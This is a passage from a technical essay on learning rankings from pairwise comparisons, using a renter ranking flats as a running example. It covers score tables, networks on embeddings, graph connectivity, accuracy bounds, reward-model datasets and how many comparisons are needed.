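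The same formula applies to a score table if each flat's feature vector is one-hot. C's vector has its single 1 where A's and B's vectors both have a 0, so the product is zero and C's score doesn't change. For a network, the formula holds approximately for a small step if we replace each feature vector with the gradient of that flat's score with respect to the weights.

Sun and colleagues contrast chatbot rankings, where a score table is enough, with the reward models used to train language models. For reward models, N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons because each response is compared once, so the comparison graph consists of separate pairs. A score table could learn which response won each pair, but not how responses from different pairs rank against each other. *Reusing Embeddings* reports a test on new candidates, which a score table can't score.

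### List positions as inputs

A network doesn't gain this ability just by being a network. Suppose its input is the flat's position in the list, as a one-hot vector. Let v_k be the weight from hidden unit k to the output, and let g_k(A) be 1 if that unit is active for flat A and 0 if the ReLU has switched it off. When the renter picks A over B, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight from input j to unit k is

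−push × v_k × [g_k(A)·x_Aj − g_k(B)·x_Bj].

If j is C's position in the list, x_Aj and x_Bj are both zero, so the gradient for C's own first-layer weights is also zero. Those weights get no training signal until C appears in a comparison.

C's score can still change, because it also depends on output weights that all the flats share. Suppose C's two first-layer weights start at 0.3 and −0.2, the hidden units' constants are zero, and the output weights are 0.5 and −0.4. Only the first unit is active, and C scores 0.15. If C's random starting weights had been −0.3 and 0.2, only the second unit would be active, and C would score −0.08. If training on other flats then triples both output weights, C's score becomes 0.45 in the first case and −0.24 in the second. The renter has said nothing about C, so the random start alone determines whether its score is above or below zero.

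Weight decay removes this randomness but adds no information. It slowly shrinks C's untrained weights towards zero, until C's hidden units depend only on their constants. Every flat without comparisons then gets the same score, as in Elo.

A program that combines list positions with real features has a milder form of the same problem, because the untrained position weights add noise to a new flat's score. Starting those weights at zero prevents this noise. Entering the list position as a single number, such as 7 for the seventh flat, lets flats share information, but it treats neighbours on the list as similar, which makes sense only if the list is sorted by something the renter cares about.

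We can detect the problem by training the network ten times from different random starts. If a flat's rank changes a lot from run to run, the answers contain little information about that flat.

### Groups that nobody has compared

A score table can relate two flats only if a path in the comparison graph connects them. Suppose the renter has compared the northern flats only with one another, and likewise the southern flats. The table gives two northern flats, A and B, scores of 1 and 0, and two southern flats, C and D, also 1 and 0. Adding 100 to every northern score would fit the renter's answers equally well, because each group has its own arbitrary zero. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that no number of comparisons within the groups can settle the order between them.

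*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) discusses both this case and the case where one group has never won against the rest, and suggests analysing the two groups separately. A renter who wants one home needs a single ranking, and a few comparisons between north and south would join the two.

Random pairing makes separate groups unlikely if there are enough pairs. According to *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025), the chance of comparing any given pair should be at least about log(n)/n for n candidates. For 40 flats this is 9.2 per cent, or 72 pairs, and about one flat on average would still have no comparisons. Three hundred random pairs is well above that minimum. A renter who browses one district at a time can still end up with separate groups, because the pairs are not random.

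Shared features can supply a common zero even when the groups are separate. Give each flat a number for quiet and a number for size, and let the score be a weighted sum of the two:

| Flat | Quiet | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (north) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B (north) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C (south) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D (south) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the renter picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, A scores 1 point higher than B, so one unit of quiet is worth 1 point. If the renter also picks C over D 73 per cent of the time, one unit of size is worth 1 point. These two weights put A 1 point above C, although the renter never compared an option from one group with an option from the other. The calculation assumes that quiet is worth as much in the south as in the north.

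It also assumes that the groups don't differ in some other way that matters. Suppose every northern flat is by the river and no southern flat is. A yes-or-no feature for the river then cancels out of every comparison, so its weight gets no gradient. Weight decay would pull the weight to zero, and the program would, without evidence, treat the river as worth nothing to the renter.

Fang and colleagues describe a rank condition for models that add a free score for each candidate to a weighted sum of features. The condition involves both the comparison graph and the differences in features. It can't hold for the renter's flats, because their features never change, so the free scores still need a penalty.

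### Well-connected and badly connected graphs

Even a connected graph can leave some pairs poorly measured. Suppose we can make 40 comparisons among five flats. We could arrange the flats in a chain and compare each neighbouring pair ten times, or compare all ten pairs four times each.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, measure the difference with a matrix called the *scaled Laplacian*. It is normalised by the total number of comparisons, whereas the "normalised Laplacian" of graph theory usually divides by the number of edges at each node. Each diagonal entry is the share of all comparisons that include a given flat. Each other entry is minus the share that goes to that pair. For the chain it is:

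```
 0.25  -0.25   0      0      0
-0.25   0.50  -0.25   0      0
 0     -0.25   0.50  -0.25   0
 0      0     -0.25   0.50  -0.25
 0      0      0     -0.25   0.25
```

Let v be the list of errors in the five scores, and L the matrix. Then vᵀLv is the squared error in the margin, averaged over the comparisons. Adding the same amount to every score changes no margin, so the smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero. The second-smallest eigenvalue is the lowest value vᵀLv can take when the errors sum to zero and their squares sum to one. If this eigenvalue is small, the scores can be badly wrong even when the margins for the compared pairs are almost right.

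For the chain, the eigenvalue is (1 − cos 36°)/2, or about 0.095. The score errors that produce it are 0.60, 0.37, 0, −0.37 and −0.60. No compared pair's margin is off by more than 0.37, but the margin between the two ends is off by 1.20. When the renter compares all pairs, the eigenvalue is 0.5.

The standard errors below are large-sample approximations for a score table, and assume that the five flats have nearly equal utilities.

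| Graph, with 40 comparisons | Second-smallest eigenvalue | Standard error, compared pair | Standard error, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: 4 pairs, 10 times each | 0.095 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Star (one flat against each other flat): 4 pairs, 10 times each | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Ring: 5 pairs, 8 times each | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| All 10 pairs, 4 times each | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

All four designs measure the margins of compared pairs with the same accuracy and differ only in how well they measure the pairs that nobody compared. Shah and colleagues prove more generally that, up to constant factors, the shape of the graph affects the best achievable error in the scores but not on the compared pairs. In their simulations with a Thurstone model, the estimated scores were most accurate when the comparisons formed a star or covered all pairs, and least accurate when they formed a chain or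 a *barbell* (two fully compared groups joined by a single pair).

The differences are much larger for 40 flats. The eigenvalue is 0.051 when the renter compares all pairs and 0.00016 for a chain. Two groups of 20 joined by a single pair give 0.00024, although the renter would have compared 381 different pairs. The table's scores for north relative to south would depend entirely on that one pair.

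### Margin and connectivity

The eigenvalue applies to a score table tested on the candidates in that table. Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea to any score function and any set of test candidates, using two ingredients that both depend on the data.

Whether the learned scores order a new pair correctly depends partly on the pair's margin, Δ_r(A, B) = r(A) − r(B), where r gives the true scores. Pairs with large margins are easier to order correctly, because a moderate error in the learned scores won't reverse them.

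The other is *connectivity*:

λ = lowest value, over all f and g in H, of [average of (Δ_f − Δ_g)² over the compared pairs] / [variance of f − g over the test candidates].

Here H is the set of score functions the network can represent, and f and g are any two of them. The top of the fraction measures how much f and g disagree about the pairs the renter compares. The bottom measures how much they disagree about the candidates we want to score, ignoring any constant difference. A connectivity near zero means two settings of the network's weights can agree on nearly every compared pair and still give the test candidates very different scores, so we can't tell from the renter's answers which setting is right.

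For a score table tested on all its candidates equally, connectivity equals the number of candidates times the second-smallest eigenvalue. It is 0.48 for the five-flat chain and 2.5 when all pairs are compared. For a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that measures how much the features vary within compared pairs relative to how much they vary among the test candidates. In the river example it is zero, because the river feature varies among the flats but never within a compared pair.

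A more flexible set of score functions can lower connectivity but never raise it, because the set includes more pairs f and g. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest calculating connectivity for a weighted sum first. If it is low, it will be no higher for a network that can represent every weighted sum. The renter can run this check on the eight features before training anything.

A score table can represent any scores for the list, so a network's connectivity on the same list is never lower than the table's. Features raise the connectivity only if they prevent the network from representing some scores. With an embedding of 2,048 numbers, the network can usually still represent any scores for 40 flats, so the connectivity is still zero if the flats form two groups with no comparisons between them. Only regularisation then links the two groups' scores.

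### What the accuracy bound says

The two ingredients come together in a lower limit on accuracy, the chance that the learned scores put a random pair of test candidates in the right order. With probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ highest value, over k > 0, of [share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k − D·C / (k²·λ)].

We may set the threshold k wherever it gives the best result. D is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. C measures how easily functions in H can fit noise. It falls as the number of comparisons grows and rises if we want more certainty (a smaller δ). It also rises if we allow larger scores, because the pairwise loss is nearly flat at large score differences and so constrains them only weakly.

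The proof takes four steps:

1. If the error in a pair's margin is smaller than the margin, the pair stays in the right order. A pair is therefore safe if its true margin is at least k and the error is below k.
2. The share of pairs with an error of at least k can't exceed the average squared error divided by k². This is Markov's inequality, and it produces the k² in the bound.
3. The average squared error on test pairs is at most 2/λ times the average squared error on the compared pairs, by the definition of connectivity.
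4. The error on the compared pairs is small if the training loss is close to its minimum, because the loss curves upwards, and C limits how far apart the training loss and the expected loss can be.

Suppose the true margins in the test pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and D·C/λ is 0.1. The best threshold is k = 0.93. About 77 per cent of pairs have a larger margin, and subtracting 12 points for estimation error leaves a guaranteed accuracy of 65 per cent. Halving the connectivity lowers the guarantee to 56 per cent. With the original connectivity, doubling every margin would raise the guarantee to 78 per cent if C stayed the same, but larger scores also increase C.

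This form of the theorem assumes that the true preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model that the network can represent, and that training finds the lowest possible loss. A more general version adds terms for cases where the model doesn't fit and training can only approach the closest Bradley–Terry model. Nobody knows D, so the renter can't calculate a guarantee, but the theorem is useful for showing which changes should help.

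### Tests with a two-layer network

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on the 16 artificial items from their convergence experiment. A network with 32 hidden units turns each item's 128 numbers into a vector of eight, and the score of one item in the context of another is the cosine similarity of their vectors. One such network supplied the true scores, and another with the same design learned from comparisons.

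The experiments measured accuracy over all pairs of the same 16 items, so they did not test whether scores carry over to new candidates. At most, they tested new pairs, and a large training set would include nearly all of the 1,920 possible questions (16 contexts times 120 pairs).

To study margins, the researchers kept the order of the items but spaced their scores evenly, 0.125 apart, from −0.875 to 1. The network was substantially more accurate with even spacing. The advantage was largest for the pairs that had been closest together, and it shrank as the number of comparisons grew. A renter can't change the spacing of their own utilities, but margins also depend on noise, so answering when rested makes every margin larger.

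To study connectivity, the researchers varied which items appeared as losers, drawing each with a probability proportional to exp(α × its true score). A negative α gives mostly easy, low-scoring opponents, and a positive α gives hard, high-scoring ones.

| α | −16 | −4 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 0.033 | 0.957 | 3.967 | 3.280 | 0.489 | 0.006 |

Connectivity collapsed at both extremes of α. To keep the true scores the same, winners have to follow the losers' formula with α + 1 in place of α. Nearly every comparison is therefore between two high-scoring items at α = 16 and two low-scoring items at α = −16, and the rest of the list hardly appears. The peak at α = −0.5 also makes sense, since that value tilts winners towards high scores and losers towards low scores by the same amount.

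Low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. The definition uses the worst pair of functions f and g, and the true scores may be easier to learn than that worst case. For the renter, the result suggests that asking only about the leading flats is risky if the scores must also be good for the rest of the list.

In a third experiment, the researchers searched for the distribution of losers with the highest connectivity and compared it with choosing losers uniformly. They varied the margins by multiplying the true scores by a factor β. The search raised connectivity for every β, but accuracy improved only when β was large. With small margins, the answers were too close to random for better pairing to help. The experiment shows what good pairing could achieve, but the search can't be used in practice because it requires the true scores,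 which the program is trying to learn.

### Four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also trained four models, each a weighted sum of frozen embeddings from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,000 comparisons apiece from four different public datasets. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of responses to instructions, using pairs labelled by a separate reward model rather than by people. This was a new-candidate test for the model trained on UltraFeedback and a shifted test for the other three.

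| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |

SHP had the highest connectivity, but the model trained on it came second in accuracy to the one trained on UltraFeedback. The researchers attribute this to UltraFeedback's larger margins. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF also had large margins, but they focus on safety and were poorly connected to the more general test pairs. Models trained on them were about eight percentage points less accurate than the one trained on UltraFeedback.

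Four datasets can't establish that margin and connectivity cause these differences, especially since the margins come from the learned scores rather than the true ones. This experiment divided by disagreement on the test pairs, so connectivity should equal 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's value on its own test set is below 0.001. Embeddings with this many dimensions probably leave some direction in which the training pairs hardly vary, and that direction sets the value because connectivity measures the worst case. The values may be useful for comparing datasets, but not as a standard that a dataset has to meet.

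### Missing features and sudden jumps

The comparisons can be connected even if the features leave out something the renter cares about. Suppose the eight facts account for three-quarters of the variance in the renter's utilities, and things like daylight and neighbours account for the rest. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, a network that learned the recorded part perfectly would put 83 per cent of pairs of new flats in the right order. If the facts accounted for only half of the variance, it would get 75 per cent right. More comparisons can't raise either limit. For flats the renter has already compared, a free score can make up for the missing features, so results can look much better on a new-pair test than on a new-candidate test.

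A network can also learn to use one feature as a substitute for another. In the city, higher floors may get more light, so a renter who wants light will tend to choose them, and the network will learn to favour high floors. This works for new flats on the same streets but fails in a district of closely spaced towers, where the tenth floor may be as dark as the second.

The network can also misjudge candidates when utility jumps between similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove an error bound for multilayer perceptrons that assumes a smooth utility function and gets weaker as the function becomes less smooth. Suppose the renter receives a housing allowance that stops at a rent of €1,000. A flat at €995 is then much better than an identical one at €1,005, but a network trained on few rents near the limit will give them almost the same score. The renter can fix this by adding a yes-or-no feature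 for whether the allowance applies. If the renter has a cat and the listing mentions a ban on pets only in the text, the renter can add a feature for the ban too.

### Candidates of a different kind

A ReLU network's output follows a straight line once the inputs go far enough beyond the training data. In the toy network, the score rises by 0.8 for every unit of area. The average flat has an area of 0, and a large house might have 6. With an average commute, the house would score 5.2, far above any flat the renter has seen, even if the renter doesn't want that much space to clean. A program that recommends the home with the highest score is especially prone to this kind of error.

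The choice of training comparisons also matters when the features stay the same. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that a weighted sum of frozen features learned more from pairs made from altered captions than from the same number of pairs from a curated preference dataset. Its explanation is that the frozen model determines what information is available, while the comparisons determine the direction of the score.

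The most direct recent evidence on small predictors comes from language teaching. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained small models, including multilayer perceptrons, on frozen embeddings of essays to predict the writers' proficiency. On essays from other collections, agreement with the true levels averaged 0.379, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper describes this as a drop of 37.9 per cent, but the digits are the same, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

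Which language model gave the best predictions on unseen collections also varied irregularly with the layer used for the embedding, so the results didn't show which model represented proficiency best. A multilayer perceptron on the largest model had the highest average on unseen collections, but according to the paper, this probably wouldn't hold for others. These predictors learned from proficiency levels rather than comparisons, but they are still relevant to a score network because both use frozen embeddings and can learn features that work only in one source.

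Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in reward models with eight billion parameters in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained a small language model on the original preference labels, used it to label more pairs, and trained the large models on those. They then tested each large model on new candidates from its own dataset and ran shifted tests on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Models that did well on their own dataset often did poorly on the others.

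The researchers suspect that fine-tuning shifts the model's internal features towards whatever distinguishes good answers in one dataset, so they added a penalty for moving those features away from their pretrained values. The penalty raised one UltraFeedback-trained model's lead over the small model on another helpfulness dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 percentage points. The penalty didn't always work. A model trained on HelpSteer3 beat its small teacher by 0.33 points on that dataset but fell 2.61 points behind the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

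A frozen embedding can't change, so a score network on top of one avoids that failure. But the essay results show that freezing isn't enough, because the small network can still rely on the wrong features from the embedding. For a renter who has begun to look at houses, the safest remedy is to compare some of them with flats. Ten such comparisons, with a yes-or-no feature for houses, would measure the general gap between houses and flats with a standard error of at least 0.63. That is too rough to separate close candidates, but it would be enough to detect a house that scores five points too high.

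## How many comparisons are needed

Whether the renter's 300 answers are enough depends on how much the program has to learn from them. The hardest case is a list of candidates without features, because the program must learn each candidate's place separately. Below, N is the number of candidates and n is the number of comparisons.

### Sorting with perfect answers

Suppose first that the renter never makes a mistake. N candidates have N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. Each answer has two possible outcomes, so n answers can form at most 2ⁿ different sequences. A program can't distinguish two orders that produce the same sequence, so finding the renter's order takes at least log₂(N!) answers in the worst case. For 40 flats, this lower bound is 160 answers. Inserting each new flat into a sorted list by repeated halving takes at most 177. The lower bound is 525 for 100 candidates, 8,530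 for 1,000 and about 1.5 million for 100,000.

Kirchner wondered what share of the possible comparisons a program needs. A reader of Kirchner's post guessed N log N comparisons for N candidates, if the answers contain no noise or contradictions. This is the right rate of growth, but the logarithm has to be base 2 because each answer has two possible outcomes. The popular figure of 3,000 comparisons for 1,000 candidates uses base 10 and is only about a third of the minimum.

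The minimum also assumes well-chosen questions. Even perfect answers determine the whole order only if the renter has compared every flat directly with the next one down, because no third flat ranks between the two and their order can't be inferred from other comparisons. Three hundred pairs drawn at random from the 780 include about 15 of the 39 neighbouring pairs, which leaves the order of about 24 unknown. Finding only the best flat takes far fewer questions. With perfect answers it takes 39, because each answer eliminates one flat.

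### What noise costs

If the margin between two flats is 0.8, the renter picks the better one 69 per cent of the time. The renter would have to answer the same question 17 times for the majority to be right with 95 per cent probability, and 67 times if the margin were 0.4. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. If the two flats have equal utility, no number of answers is enough to rank them. Any guarantee for noisy answers must therefore exclude pairs with small differences in utility.

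Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, call a ranking ε-accurate if it reverses only pairs whose utilities differ by less than ε. For a setting in which the person gives a noisy ranking of the whole list each time, they prove that the number of rankings needed grows as V/ε² in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, where V is an upper limit on the variance of the noise. Their algorithm achieves this without knowing the exact noise distribution. The number of rankings depends on the length of the list only through a logarithm. Each ranking is a single comparison only when the list has two items, and a ranking of 40 flats contains 780 pairwise results.

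A score table doesn't need repeated questions, because each flat's other comparisons also help estimate how it compares within a pair. Sun and colleagues give N log N as the theoretical minimum, up to a constant, for estimating N scores from random pairs, and N log³ N as the best known result. But proofs from 2019 and 2022, reviewed by Fang and colleagues, had already closed this gap. They show that if each pair is compared with the probability of about log(N)/N mentioned earlier, the largest error in the table shrinks to zero as the list grows. This takes on the order of N log N comparisons.

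These results show how the number of comparisons needed grows, but they leave out the constants, so the renter can't use them to work out how many answers to give. A large-sample approximation makes this possible. If utilities are nearly equal and the comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, the standard error of a margin in a score table is about √(4(N − 1)/n). For N = 40 flats and n = 300 answers, this is 0.72, so two flats with a true margin of 0.8 would be ranked correctly about 87 per cent of the time. Halving the standard error would take 1,200 answers. Shah and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this dependence on N/n by more than a constant factor.

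### What features save

If utility is a weighted sum of d features, the program has to learn d weights instead of N scores. The same approximation gives an average standard error of √(4d/n) for pairs like those the renter compared. With eight features and 300 answers, the error is 0.33, and the renter would need only about 62 answers to match the score table's 0.72. The error no longer depends on N, so scoring 40,000 flats takes no more answers than scoring 40. This reduction helps only if the eight features capture what the renter wants.

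Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound for this case in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. If the answers are perfect and the weights are positive and sum to 1, estimating every option's utility to within ε requires at least on the order of d log(1/ε) answers.

The proof is a packing argument. It fills the space of weights with as many points as possible such that, for any two points, some option's utility differs by more than 2ε. Because the weights sum to 1, only d − 1 of them are free, and about (1/ε)^(d−1) points fit. Each question has three possible answers (the first option, the second, or too close to call), so n questions produce at most 3ⁿ different records of answers. If there are more points than records, two points share a record and the program has to give the same estimate for both.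 No estimate can be within ε of two points that are more than 2ε apart, so the program fails for at least one of them.

For eight features and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 19 answers if we ignore the constant. Halving ε adds only four or five more answers, whereas with noisy answers, halving the error takes four times as many.

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the assumption of a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues also show that if we assume only that a higher value of any feature is never worse, finding the best outcome for two people jointly can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of features. Their proof uses all-or-nothing utilities, where an outcome is worthless unless it meets one of many possible sets of thresholds, so it doesn't describe an ordinary renter. But it does show that making a network monotonic doesn't, in general,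 guarantee that a small number of comparisons will be enough.

Finding the exact order of a finite list is a slightly different problem, and the number of comparisons it takes still depends a little on N. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak assumed that the candidates are points in a d-dimensional space and that a person prefers those closer to some ideal point. The number of possible rankings then grows like N^(2d), far more slowly than N!. If the true ranking is drawn at random from these, their algorithm finds it with slightly more than d log N comparisons on average, provided it can choose which pairs to compare. If the pairs were chosen at random, it would need almost all of them.

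A similar count applies when utility is a weighted sum of features. Each pair of flats divides the possible weights into those that favour one flat and those that favour the other. With eight features, the 780 divisions for 40 flats create at most about 7 × 10¹⁶ regions. All the weights in a region give the same order, so there are at most that many possible orders, compared with 8 × 10⁴⁷ without features. By this count, the minimum number of answers falls from 160 to at most 56 for 40 flats, from 8,530 to at most 122 for 1,000 flats, and from 1.5 million to at most 215 for 100,000.

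### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested a weighted sum on real people. Participants compared possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each result had six measures: years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. The program chose each question based on the earlier answers, with the goal of determining the weights to within 0.05.

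The 26 participants who finished answered 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. The packing bound for six features is about 14, again ignoring the constant. Each participant then answered ten more questions about random pairs, and the learned weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers. Leaving out the "too close to call" answers raised this to 80.0 per cent. Accuracy on all the answers was 91.2 per cent when wrong predictions were counted as correct if the estimated difference in utility was at most 0.1.

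Forty questions were therefore enough for useful predictions, but the program modelled the participants less accurately than the target of 0.05 suggests. The guarantee behind that target holds if answers are consistent and utility is a weighted sum. The error rate on clear choices was 20 per cent, so at least one of these assumptions was partly wrong.

To check the second assumption, the researchers gave language models the answers and written explanations of 13 participants. The best language model predicted 79.2 per cent of the 130 test answers, while the weighted sums predicted 82.3 per cent. The difference is only four answers, so the weighted sums did at least about as well as the language models, but the test couldn't detect a small nonlinear effect.

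Another 22 people, nearly half of those who started, gave up before answering all forty questions. They answered 8.3 on average, and the researchers excluded them. Most of those who finished had a doctorate or a master's degree, and they may have been unusually patient or consistent.

### Right predictions from the wrong weights

A program can predict a person's answers without learning what the person cares about. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) treat these as separate goals in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. If answers contain no noise and utility is a weighted sum of m features, on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons are enough for a program to predict all but a share ε of new answers, where δ is the chance that the program fails. For eight features, 90 per cent accuracy and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 110 comparisons times a constant.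 The result holds for any source of pairs, as long as the new pairs come from the same source.

Recovering the weights can be impossible under the same conditions. Suppose one flat in every pair is both cheaper and quieter. A renter who cares only about rent and one who cares only about quiet give identical answers, and any positive weights predict those answers perfectly. The two renters' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart, so any single estimate must be at least √2/2 from one of them, however many comparisons the program collects.

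Testing on new pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because pair accuracy would be 100 per cent. The failure would appear only when the renter had to choose between a cheap, noisy flat and an expensive, quiet one. This matters for choosing the best flat. The top flats on a list usually involve such trade-offs, since a flat that is worse than another in every way is unlikely to be among them.

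Noise can make the weights recoverable. If the renter's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in value between two flats can be calculated from how often the renter picks the worse one. A renter who picks the cheaper, quieter flat 73 per cent of the time values the combined difference at 1 point, and other pairs can be used to divide that point between rent and quiet. Ge and colleagues cite a proof that the error in the weights then falls as √((m + log(1/δ))/n), if the features vary enough within pairs, and they extend it to other kinds of noise. But all this information comes from the assumed shape of the errors. When a renter picks a flat that is worse in every respect, the most likely explanation is carelessness, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe, so asking about trade-offs is safer.

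Noise also makes predicting the better option harder. Ge and colleagues prove that under the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model, a manageable number of comparisons cannot guarantee accurate predictions for every possible source of pairs. Their proof uses a source that produces only near-ties. If the renter picks the better flat 50.1 per cent of the time, identifying that flat with 95 per cent confidence takes nearly 700,000 answers. This matters little to the renter, who would be almost as happy with the worse flat. Ge and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by assuming that near-ties are rare and that the features are well spread out.

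### Convergence rates for networks

A network can represent curves and interactions that a weighted sum can't, so it generally needs more data. In the paper that also tested network sizes, Luo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average squared error of the scores. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it falls as

n^(−β/(d + 2β)),

where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features and β the smoothness of the true utility function. A larger β means that more of the function's derivatives are bounded. With β = 2, both the slope and the curvature are limited, so utility can't jump or bend too sharply. The bound also requires a suitably sized network and a well-connected comparison graph.

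With β = 2 and two features, the exponent is −2/6 = −1/3, so halving the bound takes 2³ = 8 times as many comparisons. With ten features, the exponent is −2/14 = −1/7, and it takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many. The renter's eight features give a factor of 64. If the bound described the renter's network exactly, halving the squared error would raise the number of answers needed from 300 to 19,200.

In the 2026 paper on tennis matches, Luo and colleagues find a faster rate, with the same exponent applying to the error itself rather than its square. The squared error therefore falls as n^(−2β/(d + 2β)), plus a term of order N/n for the free score of each candidate. The faster rate matches a known lower limit, so no method can improve on it for every function of the given smoothness. The 2025 rate is probably slower because its proof uses the largest gap between training loss and expected loss over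 all networks of a given size, which is usually larger than the trained network's own gap.

Sun and colleagues measure error differently, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted preference probabilities. They cap the logarithm inside it so that one overconfident prediction can't make the total infinite. Their rate for a multilayer perceptron on embeddings is

n^(−(1 + α)β/((1 + α)β + d)),

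again apart from logarithmic factors, where α measures how regular the preference probabilities are and β how smooth. Close to the truth, this divergence is proportional to the squared error in the margin, so a rough comparison with the other two rates makes sense. The table shows how many times more comparisons it takes to halve each bound when β = 2.

| Bound | 2 features | 8 features | 10 features |
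|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | 64 | 128 |
| Sun and colleagues, α = 0 | 4 | 32 | 64 |
| Sun and colleagues, α = 1 | 2.8 | 8 | 11 |
| Luo and colleagues, 2026 (network part) | 2.8 | 8 | 11 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### Worst cases and good embeddings

The renter can't use any of these rates to predict how large the error will be after 300 answers. The full 2025 bound multiplies the rate by (log n)² and by powers of β and d. For eight features, β = 2 and 300 answers, the known factors alone come to about 500,000, although the scores would probably differ by only a few points. The logarithmic factor also grows faster at first than the rate shrinks, so the bound rises until n reaches about 160,000 and then falls.

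The rates must also hold for the most difficult function of a given smoothness, which varies in a complicated way along every feature at once. With an embedding of 2,048 numbers, halving the squared error would take 2⁵¹³ times as much data even at the faster rate. Yet the small networks in *Reusing Embeddings* learned from 500 to 10,000 comparisons on embeddings of that length.

The artificial data of Pukdee and colleagues show a similar gap. Their items had 128 numbers each, so at the faster rate with β = 2, halving the squared error would take 2³³, or 8.6 billion, times as much data. When they raised the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the squared error fell about sixfold, which is on average one halving for every 14-fold increase. Their test had only 16 items, so the network did not have to learn a function over the whole 128-dimensional space.

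A good embedding probably helps in the same way. If the renter's taste depends on only a few directions in the embedding, and roughly in proportion to each, learning it is more like learning a weighted sum of a few features than a general function of 2,048. We can't tell from the worst-case rates whether an embedding has this property. But the rates do suggest that, in general, irrelevant features increase the number of answers needed, abrupt changes in utility are hard to learn, and each further improvement takes more answers than the last.

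The renter can measure the trend by training on a quarter, half and all of the training answers, and computing the loss on the same validation comparisons each time. If the validation loss barely changes between half and all of the answers, another 100 answers of the same kind are unlikely to help much. With so few validation answers, the renter should use cross-validation here too, because a single split could easily hide the trend.

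### Clear preferences and regret

A renter who wants to choose well doesn't need accurate scores everywhere. If the best flat is 2 points ahead of every other, errors of less than 1 point in each score can't change the choice. The 2025 paper of Luo and colleagues turns this idea into a *margin condition*. They consider many situations, each with its own set of options, and ask how often the best option only narrowly beats another one. The condition is that the share of situations in which its chance of winning is at most ½ + t must not exceed

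c·t^(α/(1 − α)),

where c is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. This α is unrelated to the one in the bound of Sun and colleagues. With α = 0.5, halving t halves the limit on the share of close calls. With α = 0.8, it cuts the limit to a sixteenth.

Under this condition, average regret is at most proportional to the squared error of the scores raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). Without the condition, Luo and colleagues give a power of 1/3, so reducing the squared error to an eighth of its value only halves the regret bound. With α = 0.8, the same reduction in error cuts the bound to less than a quarter of its value, and as α approaches 1, to about an eighth.

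The comparison overstates the benefit of the margin condition, because a power of 1/3 is weaker than necessary. The program picks the option with the highest score, so its regret can't exceed the error in the best option's score plus the error in the picked option's score. Average regret is therefore at most proportional to the square root of the squared error, a power of 1/2, even without the margin condition. The condition gives a faster rate only when α is greater than 0.5, which means that close calls must be quite rare.

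For a single list, very close calls are also harmless. Suppose only two flats are in contention and the margin between them has a standard error of 0.72, as in the score table. If the true margin is 0.05, the program picks the wrong flat almost half the time but loses only 0.05 points each time. If the margin is 3, it almost never picks the wrong flat. Expected regret is highest at a margin of about 0.54, where the program picks the wrong flat 23 per cent of the time and the loss averages 0.12 points over all choices. With the weighted sum's standard error of 0.33, the highest expected regret is less than half as large.

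Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of ambiguous answers. They reused their simulated choices between two options with ten features, and trained a network of depth 4 and width 64 on 16,384 comparisons. In 10 to 80 per cent of the training and validation comparisons, they replaced the true preference probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6, but they left the test data unchanged. As the share of ambiguous answers grew, regret rose and varied more from run to run under both the Bradley–Terry and the Thurstone model.

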